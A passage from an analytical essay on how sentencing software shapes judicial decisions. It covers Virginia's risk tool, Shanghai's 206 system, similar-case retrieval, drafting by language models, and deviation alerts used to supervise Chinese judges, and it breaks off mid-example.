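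Compliance varied widely among judges. In an earlier policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the strictest Virginia judges diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. They also found that after Kentucky's bail reform, judges granted more bail without money, but the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Presumably many of the defendants spared money bail would have managed to pay it.

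Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) summarises later research by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These more favourable figures are compatible with the earlier result of no net change, because they concern people who got the recommendation, and the earlier study found that those without it did worse.

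Ho also argues that following the advice reduces reoffending, but the evidence for this is much weaker. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with about 26% when the judge rejected it and chose incarceration. But the judges decided who went into each group. They may have noticed something worrying that the score left out, in which case the higher figure suggests that they overrode the right recommendations. Prison itself might have made people more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found that, for defendants near the cutoff, incarceration reduced reconvictions for up to seven years after sentencing.

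Ho found that judges declined to follow lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white defendants, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in the racial gap, but it widened in the courts that responded most to the tool.

### Shanghai's 206 system

Virginia's commission controlled one tick on a cover sheet, while the people who configure Shanghai's 206 system can influence a criminal case from evidence collection to sentencing, because police, prosecutors and judges all use it.

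The Shanghai High People's Court developed 206 with iFlytek, a Chinese technology company. According to *China*, a University of Oxford survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, more than 400 court, prosecution and police officials advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build into the software. The survey mentions no defence lawyers among the advisers. The designers of the Dutch student grants system had a similar job, but with less at stake, because their software dealt with benefits such as travel allowances rather than prison sentences.

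The software first checks that the file contains all the evidence the standards require for that type of case. The aim was to prevent wrongful convictions caused by weak or illegal evidence, careless review, or differences between officials. A checklist can reveal a missing document but not a convincing fake, so one Shanghai police officer surely overstated the effect in 2019 by saying that the checks made it impossible for police to invent or omit evidence.

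To train its sentencing function, the system extracts four things from the documents of earlier cases: the punishment that the statute allows, the benchmark punishment, the sentence that the court announced, and the circumstances that made the sentence heavier or lighter. When a prosecutor enters a new case, the system uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It then returns similar cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect, and a likely sentence. Wu and Lin describe this process in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a summary of their longer article, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025).

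A prediction of the sentence a court is likely to give becomes a recommendation once officials treat the usual sentence as the right one. In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, a Chinese article on standardising sentences in the age of AI, Wang Yijue (2025) explains that software that learns from past sentences pulls new ones towards their average, but does nothing to bring that average closer to the sentence that a sound theory of punishment would give for the crime.

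Suppose that the right sentence, Ω, is 6 months and that past sentences ran from 4 to 16 months, with an average of 10. With the software, they run from 9 to 11. Defendants are now treated much more equally, which has some value, but they still serve 4 months too long on average, and the few who used to get about the right sentence no longer do. Wang gives the example of England after the 2011 riots, when courts imposed unusually severe sentences to deter others. A model that learned from those sentences would recommend similar severity in ordinary cases. So whoever chooses the case pool has some control over how harsh later sentences are, even if they don't want it.

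### What the Shanghai figures can show

In Wu and Lin's data from Shanghai's prosecution service, judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI assistance also took 23% less time.

The summary does not explain how cases came to be in one group or the other, so the difference in acceptance rates may not be due to the software. Prosecutors may have used it mostly for routine thefts and drunk-driving cases, which are quick anyway and in which judges rarely object. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in routine cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not a prosecutor used AI. If 86% of the AI-assisted cases and 52% of the others were routine, the acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8% and 65.6%. These proportions are invented but not outlandish. The prosecutors who took up the software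 first might also have been better at their jobs, or the AI-assisted cases might come from later years, when judges had grown used to accepting recommendations.

Even if AI did cause the whole gap in acceptance rates, the gap wouldn't show that judges had lost power. Suppose a prosecutor would have asked for four years and the judge would have given three. If the software predicts three, the prosecutor asks for three and the judge accepts, so the request has changed to match the sentence the judge would have given anyway. If the software predicts four, the prosecutor asks for four and the judge accepts because the number comes from an official system. The acceptance rate rises by the same amount in both cases, but the judge loses power only in the second.

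The first story has some support. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, Guo and Yang (2025) list closer alignment of prosecutors' recommendations with the judge's final sentence as a benefit of such tools. But judges can also consult 206's predictions, and two officials who see the same number will tend to agree whether or not it is sensible.

### Prosecutors

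Sentencing rules shifted power towards prosecutors well before software did. Under the federal guidelines, the charge does much to determine which row of the sentencing table applies, so the prosecutor who chooses the charge also decides much of the sentence. While the guideline range was binding, the judge could do little to offset that choice.

In Virginia, too, prosecutors influenced how the tool meant to guide judges was used. Juries decided about 2% of felony convictions and judges sitting alone about 10%, and the rest came from guilty pleas. A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the risk worksheet, and the result was available during plea talks. Only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible got a score. Staff at the sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that a score was less likely when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. Prosecutors could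 therefore keep the recommendation out of a case by settling it early, though Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that anyone manipulated the scores.

Chinese prosecutors have a more direct use for predictions because their job includes recommending a sentence to the judge. A defendant who admits guilt and accepts punishment can get a lighter sentence, and Wu and Lin report that this procedure now accounts for 87% of criminal cases. They describe how a prosecutor might show a defendant the system's prediction of three to five years, then offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now.

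A defendant who can't check the software's prediction will find it hard to refuse an offer based on it. Suppose the software predicts three to five years and the prosecutor offers three, but the judge would have given two and a half. The defendant's lawyer has no access to the system and often doesn't know that the prosecutor is using it, so the defendant takes the three years and thinks he got a good deal. If the judge accepts the recommendation, the three-year sentence enters the court's records and may later help to produce another prediction of three to five years. We don't know how often this happens, but it would let prosecutors raise the usual sentence for a crime without anyone deciding to raise it.

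Prosecutors may lose some of their own freedom in exchange. In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who had seen the system's number found it very difficult to depart from it, even when the facts of the case might have called for a different one. In Jiangsu province, according to Guo and Yang, software that drafts indictments and sentencing recommendations also tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases. It generates performance results that can count towards promotion, which weakens a prosecutor's position with the head of the office even as the software strengthens it against the defendant.

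### Vendors

A company that builds a sentencing system makes many small choices that officials may never examine, such as how to weigh a victim's forgiveness against an earlier conviction. Wu and Lin report that trade secret claims keep the algorithms in China's systems closed. The 400 officials who advised iFlytek told it what the law required, but they and the judges who use 206 today can't necessarily explain why it predicts four years instead of three in a given case. Virginia's judges, by contrast, could add up the points on the worksheet themselves.

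The University of Oxford survey lists Anhui, Shanxi, Guizhou, Henan and Qinghai among the provinces whose judicial institutions have adopted iFlytek systems similar to Shanghai's. If the systems share code, one mistaken weight could affect sentences in several provinces whose high courts never discussed it with each other. In Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, a Chinese law professor warns against "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

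There is no evidence so far that a vendor has used a sentencing tool to push sentences in a direction it favored, and vendors have no obvious reason to. A company that sells to courts mainly wants its contract renewed, so it tries to please whoever signs the contract, usually a senior court or a prosecution office. If that client asks for a narrower range or a more prominent warning, the company has little reason to refuse.

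## What do similar-case and drafting systems settle before the judge decides?

A similar-case system picks a handful of cases from thousands or even millions, and those few shape the judge's idea of a normal sentence. The list can still look more neutral than a suggested sentence, because every case on it is real. China's top court requires judges to search for similar cases, and some Chinese courts now also use language models to help draft the judgment.

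### How software finds a similar case

The software extracts features from the case file, such as the charge, the injury and whether the victim provoked the attack. It then calculates how much each case in the pool differs from the present one, ranks the pool by similarity, and displays the top few.

In an invented example, a man broke another man's jaw after the victim had shoved and threatened him. The software scores injury and provocation from 0 to 10 and gives this case 8 for both. For each earlier case it calculates

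distance = (injury weight × difference in injury) + (provocation weight × difference in provocation)

The pool holds six earlier assaults. "Triple" means that one feature has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1.

| Earlier case | Injury | Provocation | Sentence in months | Distance, injury triple | Distance, provocation triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 30 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 27 | 9 | 19 |
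| C | 7 | 1 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 9 | 6 | 19 | 9 |
| F | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 7 |

If the screen shows three cases and the system gives injury triple weight, the judge sees cases A, B and C, with an average sentence of 27 months. If the system gives provocation triple weight instead, she sees D, F and E, with an average of 8 months. Both lists are accurate, and neither contains a recommendation.

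The weights matter this much because no case in the pool combines a serious injury with strong provocation. If the pool included an earlier case with scores of 8 and 7, that case would come first on both lists. The body that configures the system therefore has more influence over unusual cases, where the judge probably needs the most help, than over routine ones, which have close matches.

Many real systems compare whole texts, so nobody enters a weight for provocation, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. *Fact-based similar case retrieval methods based on statutory knowledge* (Li, Wang and Fan, 2024) uses a dataset that grades each candidate case for similarity. A robbery in which a motorcycle passenger snatched a handbag from someone on an electric bike had a grade of 3, while a theft from an unlocked house had a grade of 0. When Li and colleagues removed the statutory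 knowledge from their system, its score for the top ten results fell from 94.6 to 90.3 out of 100. That score measures how well the system's ranking matches the grades, so whoever assigned the grades had already decided what a good result was.

A judge may have trouble finding out why a search returned one case and not another. *A Survey on Law Case Retrieval Technology* (2024) found that most Chinese case-search platforms were at an early stage and lacked stable algorithms that could explain their results.

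### Are two cases ever the same?

Chinese legal scholars disagree about how much consistency a court can demand, and part of the dispute is over whether identical cases exist. The law professor Zhou Shaohua (2020) argues in *A Rational Look at "Same Case, Same Judgment" in Criminal Cases* that they do not. To be identical, two criminal cases would have to match in the type of crime, the circumstances of the offence and the offender, and every other fact that bears on the sentence. A single legally relevant difference is enough to make them non-identical, and a closer comparison usually reveals one.

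Zhou adds that judges evaluate facts as they establish them. Taking a manhole cover from a street may be theft or the much more serious crime of endangering public safety, depending on how the judge assesses the danger. Software that sorts cases by charge would return quite different lists for the same act, depending on which charge was entered.

Zhou still wants similar judgments in similar cases, but with room for differences that a judge can justify. When an assault seriously injures one person, China's sentencing guidance allows a starting point between three and five years. Zhou thinks nobody can say in the abstract whether three and a half or four and a half years is the better sentence.

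Others put more weight on the duty to be consistent. *Should Refer to* (2024) holds that judges must follow the top court's guiding cases when the facts are similar, though they may moderately adjust the outcome for differences. Yang Zhiwen argues in *Judicial Argument for Applying Similar Cases* (2022) that a judge has to make the case for similarity by weighing what two cases share against how they differ.

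Zhou's argument counts against treating a similarity score as a finding. If a judge writes that case A is closer because the injuries were alike, a defence lawyer can reply that the victim in case A did nothing to provoke the attack. If the judge cites only a score of 92%, the lawyer has no reasoning to answer. But the argument is not a good reason to give up similar-case systems. A judge who relies on memory also compares cases that are not identical, and she draws on a small number of them and weighs them in a way that nobody can inspect.

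### When Chinese judges must search

In an early trial rule, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases before making a judgment. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, attributes the court's interest in these searches partly to its confidence in its own big data and AI.

Guidance that took effect on 31 July 2020 set out narrower conditions. According to the Library of Congress's *China: Supreme People's Court Issues Guidance on Similar-Case Searches* (2020), a judge must search in any of these situations:

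- Someone has proposed sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the adjudication committee, a panel inside the court that discusses difficult cases.
- The legal principles are unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one.
- A court president or division head orders a search as part of supervising the case.
- Other relevant circumstances call for one.

The judge starts with guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court issues. If none fits, she turns to that court's other model cases and judgments, then to those of the provincial high court, and then to judgments of the next court up and of her own court. She can stop as soon as she finds a similar case, so her own court's judgments matter only if the courts above it have no similar case. She "should refer to" a guiding case unless later law conflicts with it, but the other cases are only for her consideration.

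Susan Finder's post *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020) explains that the judge must record which platform she used, how she searched and how she used the results. This record goes into the case file, either on its own or as part of an internal trial report that the parties and their lawyers cannot see. The defendant's lawyer may therefore never learn whether the search missed the case most helpful to his client.

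Lawyers can submit cases of their own. If they cite a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. The judge may respond to other citations orally. In practice, courts often ignore even citations of guiding cases.

The duty to search may affect unusual sentences most. Cai Xilei (2023) notes in *Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan for Sentencing Information Systems* that China's guidelines let a judge adjust a calculated sentence by up to 20%. If the result still doesn't fit the crime, the judge must take the case to the adjudication committee, and the 2020 guidance then requires a search. A judge who wants to go beyond 20% therefore needs a committee referral and a search report, while one who accepts the calculated sentence may need neither. The extra work makes it harder to override the calculation, even if every committee member is open to persuasion.

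A commentary published on the Supreme People's Court Monitor suggests that the court's main motive is arguably administrative consistency within the judiciary, more than a wish to follow precedent. Gu Peidong (2022), in *Binding Force or Usefulness*, lists better supervision and management of trials among the benefits of using past cases. Neither motive is necessarily sinister, since defendants also benefit when courts apply the law consistently.

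### Who chooses the cases

In February 2024 the Supreme People's Court gained more control over the case pool by opening the People's Court Case Database. It started with 3,711 cases, 1,453 of them criminal, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024) reported fears that the database signaled the closure of the decade-old public site for court documents. Officials responded by repeating their commitment to transparency.

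The older site, China Judgments Online, publishes original court documents, while the new database contains edited cases. Finder (2024), in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, describes how a case enters the database. Lower courts, universities and members of the public can recommend one. Judges in the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court then discuss its use of the law, its reasoning and its "value orientation". If they approve, the case goes to one of the court's leaders and then to its Research Office, which reviews both format and substance. The court can later remove a case it no longer considers appropriate.

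The rules generally allow no more than two reference cases on the same specific legal issue (Wininger, 2024, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*). Two cases can illustrate how to apply a rule, but they give almost no information about the range of sentences judges impose. Chinese criminal law has more than 400 offences, and the database opened with fewer than four criminal cases per offence on average. Cai quotes a scholar who thought a national collection of model cases would need at least 10,000 for each common crime.

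The database's small size also limits its influence. Finder asked an informal sample of experienced judges in big cities about it. All said they would consult it, but several complained that it had too few cases in any one field for a real comparison. One said that the summaries left out too many facts and that the original judgments were hard to find without party names or case numbers. A judge who can't find the original has to trust the editor's view of which facts mattered.

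The rules still give judges a reason to use the database, because they count its use in judges' performance evaluations. Courts also like to have their own cases selected for it. Finder found many local courts announcing such selections online and infers that these selections help a court's performance figures. If so, a court benefits from producing the kind of judgment the Supreme People's Court wants to display.

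### Must judges consult AI in every case?

In 2022 news outlets described much stricter rules. The EurAsian Times reported that Chinese judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. It cited a paper by Xu Jianfeng, the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*, write that court software is accessible from every judge's desktop and "can provide" recommended laws, similar cases, help with drafting and corrections to documents. The paper does not describe any duty to justify ignoring these tools, and their availability doesn't mean that judges must use them.

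Other details changed between the paper and the press. The paper reports that the system saved more than 30% of judges' clerical work, while Chen's newspaper report put the saving at over a third of their workload. The paper also reports that the system saved the public travel costs equal to 200,000 person-years, while the press reported 1.7 billion working hours. Those two figures roughly match only if a person-year includes every hour of the year, not just the hours a person works.

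The 2022 rules don't support the press claim either. The 2020 guidance required a search only in certain cases, and a keyword search was enough. The duty to give reasons arose when a litigant cited a guiding case. The press may have confused the two duties. The claim may also reflect local practice, since *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) had already described algorithms that flag decisions that differ too much from the norm.

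The rules have since moved closer to half of the claim. In Wininger's translation, the 2024 database rules say that courts "shall search" the database when hearing a case, and list no exceptions. Finder reads the duty more narrowly, as applying only when a judge is already doing a similar-case search. Even on the broader reading, the judge must consult a collection of cases that officials have chosen, but does not have to explain herself to a machine.

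Xu and colleagues describe tens of thousands of separate systems rather than one national AI. Courts at each level fund and build their own, and the Supreme People's Court promotes a few nationwide. Since 2017 that court has scored the others on their progress, which pushes them to adopt software but doesn't make all the software rank cases the same way. The shared case database may standardise decisions more than the software does, because a local court's own search tool can still retrieve cases that the Supreme People's Court selected.

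### Systems that only informed the judge

Courts elsewhere have shown judges past sentences without requiring the judges to report how they used this information. Cai describes several of these sentencing information systems. A judge enters the main facts of a case and sees how colleagues sentenced similar ones, but she does not have to follow their example. She can often read individual cases in detail too.

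Canada tried first, but an attempt in British Columbia in the mid-1980s failed because the computers of the time were not good enough. At the end of the decade, British Columbia, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland began a six-year experiment. It was not extended, mainly because collecting the data and buying the hardware cost too much.

In New South Wales, judges strongly valued their discretion and the state rejected sentencing guidelines, so a sentencing information system was an acceptable alternative. The state's Judicial Commission, which the chief justice chaired, built a new version of the system between 1988 and 1996. The system held data on more than 400,000 sentences from 1990 to 1998 alone, a far larger pool than China's official database. Cai says it ran into many difficulties but does not list it among the systems that ended.

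Scotland's High Court developed its system in the 1990s, when critics were attacking the court for inconsistent sentences. The designers paid close attention to what judges wanted and recorded details such as the weapon and the victim's injuries. Only judges and clerks could use the system. This may have reassured the judges, but it also kept defendants from using the data to show that their sentences were unusually harsh. The court had set up the system to relieve political pressure and had not planned a permanent body to run it. Once the pressure eased, the court struggled to find money to keep the data current, and the system lapsed.

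Cai concludes that the idea itself did not cause the Canadian and Scottish failures. That is partly fair, since neither system ended because judges found the information useless. But the centre may have little reason to keep paying for a system that gives it no control, and Scotland's fits that pattern. These histories also don't show how much the systems changed sentences.

The same technology can easily be used to supervise judges. Cai wants China to build an information system too, but would require judges to record each step of their reasoning on a standard form. Policymakers could then monitor sentences in real time and trace unusual ones to the step that caused them. *From Experiential Rationality to Digital Rationality* (2024), by Xiao Kai and colleagues at a Shanghai district court, proposes building similar-case tools around the official database and adding warnings when a judgment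 deviates.

### When the software writes the first draft

A drafting system can settle more than a list of cases does, because it turns the file into prose that the judge may sign. How much it settles depends on which parts it writes. The systems that Chen and Li described in 2020 drafted a dispute's background and procedural history, which are usually uncontroversial. A language model can also draft the findings of fact and the legal reasoning. In the case of the broken jaw, one draft might open with the injury and mention the shove as something "the defendant claims", while another might begin with the victim's threats. Both could be accurate, and a judge could correct the slant in either only if she noticed it.

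Shenzhen, the technology centre in southern China, is the best-known example. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) dates the city's AI-assisted trials to 2023 and says they cover case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. Preparing a document reportedly takes minutes instead of an hour. According to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court says it built the system in 2024 and calls it China's first judicial assistant to use language models specialised in law. The system now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation.

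Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, according to the court, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. In 2026 the court announced that courts in dozens more Chinese cities would introduce the system.

AI may not explain all of the 50% increase in cases handled. More people may have sued, judges may have worked longer hours, or the court may have moved other tasks to clerks. The provincial comparison doesn't establish how much AI contributed, because Shenzhen's judges might have had heavier caseloads than those in the rest of Guangdong before the system arrived. Still, if drafting time really fell from an hour to a few minutes, the software probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

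The Shenzhen figures suggest that the time saved goes towards more cases rather than closer attention to each one. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about four hours per case with 495 cases, and about 2.7 hours with 744. That time has to cover reading the file, holding any hearing and checking the draft. The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on judicial AI describes such tools as support for judges, and a judge with enough time can use a draft as support. With 2.7 hours per case, rewriting a draft she half disagrees with takes time from the next case.

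Caseload figures cannot show how often this happens, but a court could learn more by having some judges write down how they intend to rule before they see the draft.

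## How do deviation alerts put a judge under supervision?

In China, a deviation alert may reach not only the judge but also the court leaders who influence her career.

### Jiangsu's deviation ratio

The high court of Jiangsu, a rich coastal province north of Shanghai, has a platform that recommends similar cases, supplies legal references, helps with sentencing, corrects errors and warns of deviating sentences. According to the University of Oxford survey, the warning works like this:

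1. The platform takes in the case file automatically.
2. It predicts a sentence.
3. It compares the prediction with the judge's sentence and calculates a deviation ratio.
4. It issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 30% and the ratio is the gap divided by the predicted sentence. If the platform predicts 24 months and the judge drafts a sentence of 16 months, the ratio is (24 − 16) / 24, or 33%, so she gets a warning.

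A judge who drafts two months when the platform predicts three also has a ratio of 33%, so she gets the same alert for a one-month difference that her colleague got for eight months. A judge who drafts 90 months instead of a predicted 120 has a ratio of 25% and gets no alert, although her defendant will serve two and a half years less than predicted. A percentage threshold therefore puts the most pressure on judges who handle petty crime, where the smallest practical change to a sentence can trigger a warning.

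The choice of divisor also affects which sentences are flagged. With a prediction of 24 months, the formula above flags any sentence below 16.8 months or above 31.2. If the court divided the gap by the judge's sentence instead, the limits would be about 18.5 and 34.3 months. The second formula would therefore flag more of the lenient sentences and fewer of the severe ones, and a judge who sees only the warning could not tell which formula her court had picked.

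An alert may also mean that the prediction is wrong. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*, a Chinese study, trained a neural network on 460,486 published judgments and used the gap between predicted and actual sentences to look for ones that were too light or too heavy. Legal experts then checked two representative cases, far too few to estimate how often such a system raises a false alarm. When most sentences are sound, even a low false alarm rate can make most alerts mistaken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft sentences are unjustifiable, and the software catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It then raises 65 alerts, of which 49 are mistaken, so a supervisor who assumed that every alert meant an error would be wrong about three times out of four.

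### Who sees the warning

Accounts of Chinese alerts differ on who receives them. Li Lin and Tian He (2017), in the English edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a report on court technology, describe a warning that reminds the judge to double-check. They reasonably argue that one judge can know only a limited number of cases, so she can't easily tell whether courts elsewhere would treat her defendant the same way. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" of this kind.

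In other accounts, the warning also goes to court leaders (a court's president, vice-presidents and division heads). Fan Chuanming, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes systems that warn of a major departure from similar cases so that these leaders can step in. Luo, drawing on fieldwork and documents, reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify a deviation to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms propose a correction. Luo does not say how many courts impose this duty, so it may be a local practice.

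A private reminder takes the judge a few minutes to consider and may improve her sentence. Having to justify herself to court leaders makes overriding the alert much more burdensome. One provincial high court told Luo that it was moving from people watching people to an algorithm watching people. That seems only partly right, because a person still decides what happens to a judge after an alert.

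### How court leaders regained their power of review

Chinese judges once needed a leader's approval to issue a judgment. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that this system was opaque and led to widespread corruption and unlawful interference. Reforms from 2015 stopped leaders from signing off on cases they had not heard, gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their judgments, and required a record of any intervention.

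Leaders kept a duty to supervise what the rules call the "four types of cases":

- group disputes that may affect social stability
- difficult cases with a significant impact on society
- cases that may conflict with a decision of the same court or a higher one
- cases in which someone has accused the judge of a violation

A deviation alert fits most easily under the third type, because a leader could treat a sentence far from the predicted one as a possible conflict with earlier decisions.

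Under the new division of power, some judges resisted supervision in the name of independence, and leaders worried that stepping in would count as illegal interference. Judges also had a practical reason not to report sensitive cases. They couldn't close a case marked as one of the four types without a leader's signature, and delays hurt their performance figures. In *The Mechanisms and Motives of Court Leaders' Supervision*, Fan Chuanming (2024) cites an estimate that courts marked only about 2% of cases this way.

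The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, built a platform so that it no longer has to rely on judges to report these cases. The platform sorts new cases with a decision tree and sends any of the four types to a court leader. It flags a case for its type and not for the sentence, so this is not a deviation alert, but it shows what can happen after software flags a case. The leader chooses from a list of measures. He can read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to report on the case or even replace her. He can't change her ruling himself, but if he objects to it, he must send the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee.

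The platform also records when a leader doesn't respond, and when he decides not to supervise a case. It can pass the most sensitive cases to the next court up, and if a judge misses a deadline, it can freeze her case until the leader has reviewed it. As Papagianneas notes, the system monitors the supervisors as well. This makes it harder for a leader to influence a case through a private conversation, which Yibin's rules forbid. It also gives him a reason to query a judgment he has no real doubts about, because he would look bad if the case later caused trouble and the record showed he had ignored a warning.

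In 2021 the Supreme People's Court set out leaders' supervisory measures for the whole country. According to Fan, it also let courts apply them to further cases, including planned death sentences, acquittals and sentences below the statutory minimum. In 2023 the courts began to promote a wider review called *yuehe*, roughly "read and check". For all four types of cases and many others, guidance from early 2024 requires a leader to read the finished judgment before it goes to print. Courts can review the rest by sampling, at the judge's request or not at all.

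The leader may edit the wording of a judgment but not its outcome. If he disagrees with the outcome, he can ask the judge to reconsider or refer the case for discussion. Some Chinese scholars therefore regard *yuehe* as review rather than a return to approval. Fan thinks it is stricter, because a judgment that needs review can't be printed until the leader clears it, which in effect gives him a veto. Court officials defend the check as the quickest and cheapest way to correct errors internally. It could help a defendant whose sentence is far too harsh, since he wouldn't have to wait for an appeal.

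The guidance also lets courts exempt kinds of cases from this review if "intelligent assistance" or similar mechanisms have already made judgments in them uniform. If too many of those judgments lead to appeals or reversals, the court should make review compulsory again. Judges who follow the software closely can thus reduce supervision of their whole division, and a colleague who keeps departing from it might bring that supervision back.

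### Working under constant view

*The Judge under Constant View* (Fan, 2024) compares the digital court to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see every inmate but no inmate could tell whether the guard was looking. The philosopher Michel Foucault used this design to explain how people who might be watched start to police themselves.

Court leaders used to supervise judges through documents, such as requests for approval or finished judgments, which reached them late and showed little about how the judge had worked. Now they can open a case at any stage and see what the judge has done. In Taizhou, a city in Zhejiang province, the intermediate court's system has 60 risk indicators and issues red, yellow and blue alerts. Under what Chinese courts call silent management, a judge who stays within the preset standards sees no sign of supervision,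 but she knows that court leaders can look at her cases.

Courts also use data from these systems to assess judges, and the results affect their rank, bonus and whether they remain on the roster. Fan argues that a self-interested judge will therefore limit her discretion and meet the formal standards, because this saves time and reduces her risk of blame. Sentences then become more alike because of outside pressure, even if judges do not agree on what the law requires. In a later article, *The Operation and Institutional Logic of Trial Management*, Fan (2025) warns that supervision could replace coherent legal principle with consistency of policy and make court hearings matter less.

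The prison analogy describes the judge's uncertainty well, although judges are not prisoners and systems such as Yibin's also log what the supervisors do. It also fits the order in which Shanghai built its "digital court". According to a tender for software to assist judges, the project started in 2023 with supervision, through alerts about flawed cases, and would now extend to helping judges with their work. The supervision software described in a companion tender would include warning points inside the judges' case system, so that supervisors can act before a judgment instead of afterwards.

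There is very little evidence on how often any of these alerts changes a ruling. Papagianneas studied courts' own reports on two platforms and concluded that the reports don't support any claim about how the systems affect judges' behaviour. In one of the reports, the high court of Jiangxi province admitted that some local courts made little use of its platform. Luo's fieldwork suggests that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, but it includes no figures.

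Even a full count of alerts could understate their influence. If a judge knows that 16 months will trigger a warning and 17 won't, she may draft 17 from the start. The threshold has then changed her sentence without producing an alert, so alerts may strongly influence a court that receives few of them. A researcher who knew the threshold could look for this by checking whether sentences cluster just inside it.

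### How much do judges differ?

Deviation alerts would have little purpose if sentences depended only on the facts of the case. In *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion*, Wu Yuhao (2021) examined 47,655 prison sentences given by 340 presiding judges in Beijing's lowest-level courts between 2014 and 2020. For each of five crimes, Wu split the variance of the sentences, or how widely they spread, into differences between judges and differences among the same judge's cases. For theft, these were 18.08 and 214.20, so differences between judges made up 7.8% of the total.

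| Crime | Sentences | Share of variation between judges | Standard deviation between judges, in months | Judges beyond one standard deviation | Judges beyond two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 23,300 | 7.8% | 4.3 | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6,300 | 6.1% | 11.2 | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 12,835 | 11.3% | 4.8 | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 1,763 | 7.0% | 10.3 | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Causing a serious traffic accident | 3,457 | 5.3% | 2.8 | 23.2% | 6.9% |

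The figures in months are standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. They are the square roots of Wu's between-judge variances. Differences between judges account for 5–11% of the variation, which can mean a lot to a defendant. A thief whose judge is one standard deviation harsher than average can expect about four extra months. Wu suggests that judges differ most over intentional injury because those cases involve many circumstances without an objective scale, such as provocation or a quarrel between neighbours.

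As Wu describes it, this first calculation doesn't adjust for the facts of each case. Chinese courts are supposed to assign most cases at random, which should make judges' caseloads more alike, but a judge who happened to get the worst frauds would still look harsh.

The last two columns come from a second calculation that does adjust for the facts, including the amount stolen, the injuries, any confession and earlier convictions. It compares each judge's average with what Wu calls the collective experience of all the judges. Most judges were close to it. For every crime, more outliers were harsh than lenient. Wu treats the choice between the two limits as a matter of policy and wants supervisors to leave alone the judges who are near the average.

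Wu is most concerned about judges who deviate for several crimes, since this may reflect their general attitude to punishment. Seventy-three judges exceeded the one-standard-deviation limit for two or more crimes, but chance would produce almost as many. On average a judge had tried cases involving 3.4 of the five crimes, and about a quarter of judges fell outside the limit for each crime. If those results were independent, between 65 and 73 judges would fall outside it at least twice. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the seven judges who were unusually harsh on three or more crimes, since chance would produce only two to four.

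The average judge in the robbery data had only 11 cases, so two or three unusual ones could make her an outlier. Wu also points out that a superior or the adjudication committee may have influenced a sentence issued under the judge's name.

For these reasons Wu would publish the data and the method, tell judges about the monitoring and let them object to it. A supervisor would have to interview a judge flagged as an outlier before evaluating her, and could never rely on the algorithm alone. Wu's method examines completed judgments, which leaves a judge freer than an alert on her draft does. EU law makes a similar distinction in its exception for some software that detects deviations.

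Wu defends the average as a standard because judges adjust to what they see around them. Chinese guidelines, for example, allow a sentence increase of 10–40% for repeat offenders. If reoffending became less of a problem, most judges might move towards 10%, and a judge who still added 40% would stand out. This argument is good as long as judges form their views independently, but it weakens once alerts push them towards the average, because their agreement then partly reflects the alerts.

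### A limit that tightens itself

Alerts can also shrink the range of sentences far more than anyone intended. Suppose judges' preferred sentences for a certain kind of theft follow a normal distribution with an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6. The court sets the alert limit at 1.5 standard deviations, or 9 months, from the average. Judges who wanted to give less than 15 months now give 15, and those who wanted more than 33 give 33.

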